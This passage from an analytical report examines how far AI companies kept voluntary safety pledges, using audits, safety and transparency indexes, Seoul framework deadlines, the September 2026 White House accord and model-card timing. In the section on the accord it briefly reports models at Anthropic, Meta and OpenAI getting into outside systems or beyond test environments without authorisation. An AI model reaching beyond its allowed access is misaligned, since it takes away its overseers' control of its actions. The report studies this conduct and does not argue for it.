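Some of these averages depend on how the auditors treated promises that did not apply. Half the companies had no flagship model that produced images or sound, so they received all four marks for the watermarking commitment by default. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9%, higher than on any other commitment. Palantir also received three default marks for protecting model weights, because as far as the auditors knew it did not develop frontier models. Its seven default marks made up half its total of 14. The 17% average for weight security, with eleven companies at zero, gives Palantir a zero. If its default marks count, the average is 22.9% and ten companies have zero.

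People who cite the results can easily leave out such details. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, cited the audit as showing that companies had the "highest commitment" to measures such as watermarking, although the score shows no commitment for half of them.

### Why some promises scored better than others

Specific wording does not explain the pattern of scores. The list of risks that red-teaming should cover is among the most specific passages in the White House text, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met that indicator. The promise to reward people who report weaknesses is also fairly concrete, and eight companies scored zero on it. The promise to protect children is very vague, yet eleven companies earned the mark. Meta earned it for working with child-protection organisations, although the auditors pointed out that encryption on its platforms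 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did contradictory things elsewhere. The wording on trust and safety teams is just as vague, but there the auditors set a standard that only Google and Inflection met. The score for a vague promise therefore depends heavily on where the auditors set the threshold.

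How much each promise required explains more. The more a promise required beyond membership, the fewer companies could show that they had kept it. All sixteen companies met the indicator for joining a forum, because all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group convened by the government's standards agency. Only seven met the harder indicator of belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the mark for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Bug bounties fit this explanation poorly, since companies of this size could easily afford one.

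The public-reporting commitment allows a closer comparison because all seven of its indicators require only publication. Every company described its model's capabilities, and every company but Apple listed prohibited uses. Only five reported safety evaluations, and only five reported adversarial testing results. Companies describe a model's capabilities to sell it, and they probably list prohibited uses partly to protect themselves. Safety results take work to produce and may put customers off. These two explanations are hard to separate, but under either one, companies most consistently published what they would have had a commercial reason to publish without a pledge.

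The audit counts only what outsiders can see, so companies would score badly on a promise they all kept in secret. The very low score for weight security is therefore not a fair test of whether companies neglect promises that outsiders cannot check.

### Two broader indexes

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on much more than their promises. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, including the companies' own documents, benchmark results, lawsuits and answers to a questionnaire. Seven outside experts used this evidence to award letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Each expert graded only some of the areas and chose how to weigh the indicators within them. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and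 averaged them within each area and then across the six.

Anthropic scored highest with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, Meta received a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. DeepSeek from China, Mistral from France and xAI failed.

The grades have not risen much over time. In the first edition (2024), Anthropic received a C and the other five companies a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The third edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, covered eight companies. Between that edition and the fourth, Meta's grade rose, four fell (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) and three stayed the same. But the test had also changed. The institute had added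 indicators on serious incidents and military use and appointed a new grader, and xAI had stopped answering the questionnaire.

Another problem with using the index to judge whether pledges work is that it gives companies credit for signing them. Its indicators include whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Four companies have no safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute says they still received some credit in that area for signing relevant commitments, which one grader dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Two of the four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, also gained a little for having dedicated safety teams. If signatories score higher than other companies, it is partly because the graders counted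 their signatures.

The institute is not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies like itself that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that open models, which anyone can scrutinise, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

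Mistral's defence fits less well with the results of an index of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. Developers of open models scored higher than others on average, but Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year, and it finished in the bottom group with Midjourney and xAI. IBM, another open developer, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. A company that releases its weights can still publish little about its training data, how it tests its models or how people use them.

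The average company's score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025. Much of the rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The fall is also hard to interpret because the 2025 edition was the first to revise the indicators, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges. That edition also added companies, and the researchers gathered the evidence themselves for six that did not submit reports. But some of the decline is clearly real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

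A company can do well in one scoring and badly in another, since it can be open about its training data without testing its model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI came first in the White House audit but ranked fifth in 2025 among the six companies included in all three editions of the transparency index. IBM scored 53.3% in the audit, with no marks for red-teaming or weight security.

### Grading the content of safety frameworks

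Companies could keep their Seoul promise with safety frameworks that committed them to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it measures them and decides what is acceptable, what it does to reduce them, and who makes and checks the decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 75% for a detailed one with minor gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than firm wording such as "we will".

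Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's was lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company described a proper process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already considered. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

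The graders took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades, and they describe it as aspirational. The median score of 18% therefore does not mean that companies kept 18% of what they promised in Seoul. The graders also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal without devising new provisions.

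In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their chosen thresholds. A simpler count, closer to that promise, is how many companies' frameworks set conditions for halting. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. It found accountability provisions in all twelve, but such provisions can contain little. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere's framework, one of the twelve, 7% for risk governance.

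Graders who read the same document can also value different things. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework slightly higher than Google DeepMind's (21% to 20%) because Meta made more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind more often left decisions to its own discretion. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-, even though they used criteria and background evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their grading. The experts had newer versions of the frameworks, which may explain some of the difference. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42.

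### What the documents leave out

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the White House pledge did not oblige companies to publish evidence that they were keeping it. The auditors accept that companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, but argue that they could disclose more without helping attackers, since each security indicator had been met by at least one company. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights and leaves that spending out of its index, but neither its approach nor the auditors' shows whether the weights are safe.

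Published evidence can also make a company look better than it is. The institute cannot check official reports, so it assumes they are truthful when scoring the safety index. The audit gives only yes-or-no marks, which cannot distinguish a week of testing from six months. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of the model GPT-4o in one week. OpenAI received the audit's mark for internal red-teaming based on documents about a later model, o1. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital-rights group, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible development without much of the follow-through.

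Assessors sometimes disagree about whether a practice exists. The audit credits OpenAI with extending its bug bounty to cover problems with its models, citing a 2023 document. But Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer in 2024 that the programme excluded such problems. He also thought the White House wording was so loose that a bounty with many exclusions would arguably comply. In his view, the bounties of Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded people who tricked a model into breaking its rules.

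The auditors' disagreements give some idea of the margin of error. They initially differed on 117 marks, about seven per company. Their 75.6% agreement is roughly halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% or so expected if each had awarded 53% of the marks at random. Discussion may have corrected many mistakes, but OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one mark, which is weak evidence that it kept more of its promises. The 21-mark gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large for scoring errors to explain.

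Companies have disputed some of the judgements, or at least described their conduct more favourably. Meta says it kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The auditors counted that as public reporting and required information sharing to include more than public material. Salesforce claims credit for its bug bounty, but the auditors found no indication that the programme covered its AI systems. Transformer asked Meta why it did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, one of the risks named in the White House text. A spokesperson replied that Meta did not test for this specifically but did assess whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a precursor. Meta scored zero on the audit's item for covering all the listed risks, and its reply suggests that score was correct.

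### Before signing, and without signing

To estimate the effect of the White House pledge, researchers would need scores from before companies signed or scores for similar companies that did not sign. Neither index has a baseline from before the pledge, because the first transparency index came out in October 2023, three months after the first companies signed, and the first safety index came out a year later. The audit also did not separate old practices from new ones, so a company could earn a mark for something it was already doing. The auditors' standard search query asked what a company had done "since the beginning of 2023", which was more than six months before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did.

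All the companies in the audit had signed the White House commitments, but only six of the 13 in the transparency index had. Those six averaged about 48 and the other seven about 35, calculated from the scores and group averages that Wan and colleagues report. Most of that difference is due to IBM. Without it, the signatories' average falls below 40, and two non-signatories, AI21 Labs and Writer, scored far higher than any of the other five signatories. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know more about a model before they buy it. In this small group, a company's customers seem to matter more to its score than whether it signed.

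Wan and colleagues made a similar comparison for the European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law. Signatories scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as how customers may use their models. But the EU published the code in July 2025 and the researchers had finished scoring by October, so the code had little time to change what companies disclosed. The companies that signed were probably somewhat more open to begin with. The White House signatories could also have been more open before they signed.

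Being scored may also change what companies publish. Every company the transparency index covered in both 2023 and 2024 released new information when the researchers asked for it. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's questionnaire was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in saying so, but the transparency index suggests the effect is real. If a company discloses more after signing a pledge, the reason may be that researchers have begun to grade it.

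The auditors recommend that signatories publish a report about six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did about each commitment and whether they acted differently because of the pledge. They single out Anthropic for a web page that lists all its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such a page makes it easier to check whether a company followed through, but it cannot by itself show which actions the company would have taken anyway.

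## What companies did when a promise had a deadline

A promise with a deadline is easier to study than one without, because researchers know when to expect a change in behavior. If companies publish their first safety policies within days of one another, just before a deadline they all agreed to, a slow general trend is an unlikely explanation.

Of the main joint statements since 2015, two are known to have deadlines. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 gave companies until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. The White House accord of September 2026 had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when its signatories agreed on several for the end of December and the end of January.

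### What the Seoul signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later: the American coding-model start-up Magic, the chip designer Nvidia, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the British government added their names to its page on the commitments.

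Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA's copy of the full text describes what the framework should cover. The company should assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It should set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It should also describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it can't bring the risk back below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

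Suppose a company sets its threshold for intolerable risk at releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company may still release it if it judges that safeguards bring the risk below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, it has promised to stop. Few joint statements contain a promise that could cost a company as much, since keeping it might mean abandoning a model after paying to train it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed this promise in particular when the companies signed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

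The company judges itself at most of these steps. Its home government and other "trusted actors" should contribute to setting the thresholds, and outsiders should in principle be able to tell whether a model has crossed one, but the text assigns nobody outside the company to check. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. They may also withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The text contains no penalty for missing the deadline or ignoring a threshold.

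### Who published a framework, and when

According to METR, three of the original sixteen signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had detailed policies before they signed. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's first version to September 2023. The pledge cannot have produced these frameworks, although Google DeepMind released its own only four days before the signing and may have had the summit in mind.

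| When the company published a framework for severe risks | Original sixteen signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Summer 2024 | Naver | Magic |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (as a draft) | None known |
| By March 2025, exact date uncertain | None | Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
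| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The thirteen original signatories that had no earlier framework are the most informative group for judging the deadline's effect. They had nearly nine months to write a framework, and seven did. The four later signatories are less informative. Magic had published its policy months before its name appeared on the official list, and 01.AI and MiniMax may have had only days to write one.

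xAI has the weakest claim of the seven to have met the deadline, because its February document was marked as a draft and the company did not finish it until August 2025. IBM and Samsung each published a document, but METR counts neither as the kind of framework they had promised. IBM's document summarises its existing governance practices, and Samsung's covers AI that runs on devices such as phones.

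No company that missed the deadline seems to have caught up later that year. METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in March, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve companies in December. The Future of Life Institute still found no framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) in its 2026 index. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the pressure came from the summit. Once the ministers and journalists had left, a company that had not published a framework had little more to lose by continuing to hold out.

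The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that monitors technology companies, applied a stricter test when it graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that only six had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. The other ten included Meta and xAI, which METR counts as having published. Grades ranged from F, which six companies received, to Anthropic's B-. METR's count is higher because it recorded only whether a company had published a framework at all, which ten of the original sixteen had done by March.

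### What else could have moved them

The publication dates are the best evidence that the pledge had an effect. Of the seven original signatories that produced their first framework after signing, six published it in February 2025. If each company had published only when it needed such a policy, the frameworks would probably have appeared at different times, since a cloud provider like Amazon and a smaller developer like Cohere have different products and plans.

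Some of these companies might have written a framework even if they hadn't signed anything. METR had introduced the idea in 2023, the three leading developers had already adopted it, and METR offered sample drafts. Competitors that sold to cautious businesses, or hired from the same pool of researchers, had reason to want a framework too. These reasons would explain why Microsoft or Amazon wrote one at some point, but not why both finished in the same month.

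Regulation is another possible cause. Several laws now require frameworks. The European Union's AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, and companies could see that it would impose duties on developers of the most capable models. But its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, so a company preparing only for the law could have taken longer.

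At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A company might also have published its own thresholds in the months before Paris because it hoped to influence the official ones.

It is harder to separate the effect of the pledge from that of the summit. Large companies like to have something to announce when heads of government gather, and a new safety policy is an obvious choice. Google, which already had a framework, released a revised one in the days before the summit. It may have done so because of its promise or because it wanted good publicity in Paris. For the companies publishing for the first time, the deadline coincided with the chance for publicity, so timing alone cannot show which prompted them to publish. The evidence would be much better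 if the organisers had set the deadline well away from the summit.

Companies that never signed provide a rough comparison. METR knew of twelve developers with such frameworks in December 2025, and all twelve were signatories. They included nine of the seventeen signatories without an earlier framework. The difference between signatories and non-signatories is large, but it exaggerates the effect of signing. The non-signatories included DeepSeek and Alibaba, which work under different laws and face different customer expectations. A company that refuses to sign may also have decided beforehand that it does not want a framework.

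Some companies signed and then published nothing, which shows that signing was not enough to make a company publish. Some had excuses. Most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, and it was no longer competing to build the most capable models. IBM and Samsung could have argued that they had no frontier models, which the commitments define as matching or exceeding the most advanced models available. But the promise to publish a framework did not depend on having a frontier model, and Cohere, Naver and G42 published theirs even though they were hardly at the frontier either. Mistral's failure to publish is the hardest to excuse. It was the leading European developer, its own government hosted the summit at which the framework fell due, and it still had not published one ten months later.

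The pledge probably made several frameworks appear sooner. It is much less certain how many would never have appeared without it, because by the end of 2025 the larger companies had legal reasons to write one anyway.

### Whether the frameworks contain the promised thresholds

Soon after the signing, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the commitments more real than almost any others the companies could have made. But the post also criticized people for paying almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained and mostly noticing which companies had one. If that was right, a company could get most of the credit by publishing any framework.

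The nine companies that published for the first time after Seoul differ considerably in how much of the promise they included. The table covers the thresholds and the two halves of the promise to stop. It uses METR's December 2025 comparison, which accounts for some later revisions.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
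| G42, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only three of the nine have all three elements, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before Seoul, have all of them. In total, six of the twenty signatories do. The companies with no earlier policy needed the pledge most, but they were less likely to include what it called for. This may be because a company writing to a deadline does the minimum. It may also be because the three companies with earlier frameworks had helped to shape the idea, so the Seoul text described something close to what they already had.

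METR uses "threshold" to mean a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger precautions. Some of the companies' thresholds are much easier to apply than others. Microsoft sorts a model's abilities into four levels. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches "high" if, among other things, it meaningfully helps someone with a scientific or technical education to develop and deliver a known weapon. Evaluators could test this, for example by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, but they would still have to decide how much help is "meaningful".

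Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of its listed threat scenarios. The word "uniquely" could make the threshold harder to reach as the industry advances, since a dangerous model might be no more useful to an attacker than one a competitor has already released. xAI describes quantitative thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves open whether it will. Magic called its capability levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying a frontier coding model.

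Cohere counted as having published a framework despite departing far from the Seoul commitments, which called for a focus on severe risks. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. These are serious harms, and arguably the relevant ones for a company that sells language models to businesses, but the framework sets no threshold beyond which Cohere would refuse to build or release a model.

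Even promises that sound firm can contain an escape clause, which lets a signatory drop the promise under stated conditions. Meta limited the protections against theft of its most dangerous models to what is "commercially practicable", which could excuse it from almost any expensive measure. In Google's revised framework, whether the company adopts some safeguards depends on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This is a reasonable position in a stag hunt, because a company that holds back alone gains little and protects nobody. But if every developer adds the same condition, each can wait for the others indefinitely, and the companies had attached no such condition to their promises in Seoul.

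The Midas Project similarly found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of only 18%. The frameworks were also open to revision. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by November 2026, five of them that year, and Axios reported in July 2026 that companies were retreating from their safety pledges.

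### The Chinese signatories and China's own commitments

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, had published a framework by December 2025, while nine of the other fourteen signatories that started without one had. This is weak evidence of a national difference, because it rests on only three companies, two of which were late additions. Still, a promise to the British and South Korean governments may have mattered less to companies whose most important regulator was in Beijing. The Chinese government already required providers of public AI services to undergo a security assessment, and publishing a framework in English for a summit in Paris would not have satisfied that requirement.

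Chinese companies also made a joint pledge. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body, announced safety commitments with seventeen signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on the safety of advanced systems.

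The Chinese pledge is closer in substance to the White House commitments of 2023 than to the Seoul text. Its signatories did not promise to define intolerable risks or to stop development if they could not control them, and they had no shared deadline by which outsiders could check what each had done. The pledge therefore offers no comparable test of follow-through. It does weaken the common claim that Chinese developers would never sign such a commitment, since DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul text, promised much the same basic practices that American companies had promised eighteen months earlier.

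### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that also bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight they agreed on:

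1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should also prevent models from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
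4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

According to the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should implement" these layers. Some early coverage made this sound stricter. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carried a report from the Indian news agency ANI, used "must" and "mandates". But the accord's last lines are firmer than "should". In them, the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. The text as a whole is a pledge, but a company that fell behind could interpret it in its own favor.

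The accord has no penalty clause. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Semafor and Politico reported that Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated a draft before the lunch (summarised in Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Huang gathered support among the guests, and some of Politico's sources credited him and administration officials with helping to shape the text.

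This history makes it harder to attribute later conduct to the accord. A company that drafts its own promise is unlikely to include anything it doesn't expect to be able to do. Five of the six had also signed in Seoul, Nvidia had joined later, and all six had published frameworks that already contained some form of accountability. The passage about models that hack into other systems had an obvious cause in a series of incidents at three of the signatories, a connection Mascellino makes. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. These three companies would probably have tightened their controls even without the accord.

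### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December 2026, representatives of the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The list of participants named SpaceX, which owns xAI, in place of xAI. The White House then published the dates set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column of the table shows what an outsider could check.

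| Deadline | What each company agreed to | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team, but not how much authority it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
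| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Whether the company reports that the committee met |

None of these deadlines had passed by 6 December 2026, so no company has yet kept or missed one. The roadmap is the only item the companies specifically agreed to announce. The board meeting is a weaker promise than the rest, because a company whose committee met late could still say it had tried. The White House said the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to a Reuters report quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

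Auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, agree on a narrow assignment in the spring and receive a report a year later without missing a deadline. After Seoul, most companies that responded produced a document on time, but the documents had gaps. The new deadlines could easily lead to the same result, because they mostly require only that something exist by a given date.

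### Who chooses the auditor

Zuckerberg and Amodei, who signed the accord, both called it a start. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

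The practical argument for a voluntary accord is that Congress was not about to pass anything better. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes Congress as deadlocked and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. If the realistic alternative was no federal rule, even a loose promise to bring in outside auditors could improve matters, particularly if the companies learn which kinds of audit work before the law requires them.

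Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected that approach. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. By his reasoning, a board can learn from four layers of oversight that a model is dangerous, but releasing it before a rival does remains just as profitable.

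Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a narrower problem that is easier to fix. The accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might accept an assignment that excludes the most serious risks, and customers who see only a favourable report would not know. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, and stricter requirements would probably bring it business, which is a reason to be careful about her remedies, including accreditation where appropriate. But the gap is clear from the accord's wording.

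In practice each company chooses its own auditor. The accord calls for companies to "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator, and the White House's December statement refers to hiring one, but neither gives the government or anyone else a right to approve the choice. An auditor that wants to keep a client has some reason to avoid embarrassing it. Under the accord, the auditor also reports to a committee of the client's own board. An audit helps expose broken promises only if the auditor can see the relevant evidence and the findings reach someone who will act on them. Desai suggests that auditors disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods, have their work independently reviewed for quality and state clearly what they did not examine. The companies could adopt all of these practices at one of their regular meetings without waiting for a law.

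Some steps already resemble compliance. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, a month before the companies agreed on a deadline for hiring auditors. But he had promised that work in an essay of his own, so the accord should not be credited for it. If Anthropic names the same evaluators as its auditor on 31 December, it will have met the deadline without changing much in response to it.

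Comparing the six signatories with Microsoft and Amazon is a better test. Both companies published frameworks after Seoul and had representatives at the lunch, but neither agreed to the new dates. If the signatories have auditors and board committees in place by February 2027 and these two have nothing similar, the accord will plausibly explain some of the difference. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and either might hire auditors because its customers want them or because it doesn't want to look worse than its competitors. If the reason is competition, the accord would have influenced companies that never signed it, and a simple comparison would understate its effect.

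## Checks on released models and products

Once a model is released, outsiders can check more than the company's safety framework. They can compare the dates of the model's safety report and its launch, and ask who examined the model before release. Anyone with an account can also try to bypass its safeguards.

### When model cards appeared

In both the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, developers promised to report publicly on what new models can do and what risks they carry. Neither sets a deadline, so a report published three weeks after a launch is not formally late. But anyone who had to decide in the meantime whether to rely on the model did so without the report.

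| Release | Public launch | First card or safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days (34 for detailed results) |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No report planned |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
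| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | None |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released without a model card, caused the most trouble. A week after the launch, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google's head of product for Gemini then said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model went into full production. But TIME pointed out that Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. When Google published the card, it had only a brief section on safety. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report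 of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April, Google added 17 pages of test results, in which it reported that the model had improved significantly, but not yet dangerously, in areas including hacking.

In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, an activist group that published their letter, says in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that the late model card violated the spirit of the commitments. The commitments set no deadline, so this charge could hardly be stronger. PauseAI also says that Google explicitly violated its promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. The April update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any, and later technical reports did not name them either.

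Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that the testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute, but that the UK institute had received the model only after its release. The lawmakers had the better case on public disclosure, because the Seoul text asks companies to explain the role of outsiders publicly, and Google did so five months after the launch, in answer to a reporter. The letter also asked for changes that would make the promise easier to check. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, the lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to publish reports on a set timetable, and to name its testers and the dates of their tests.

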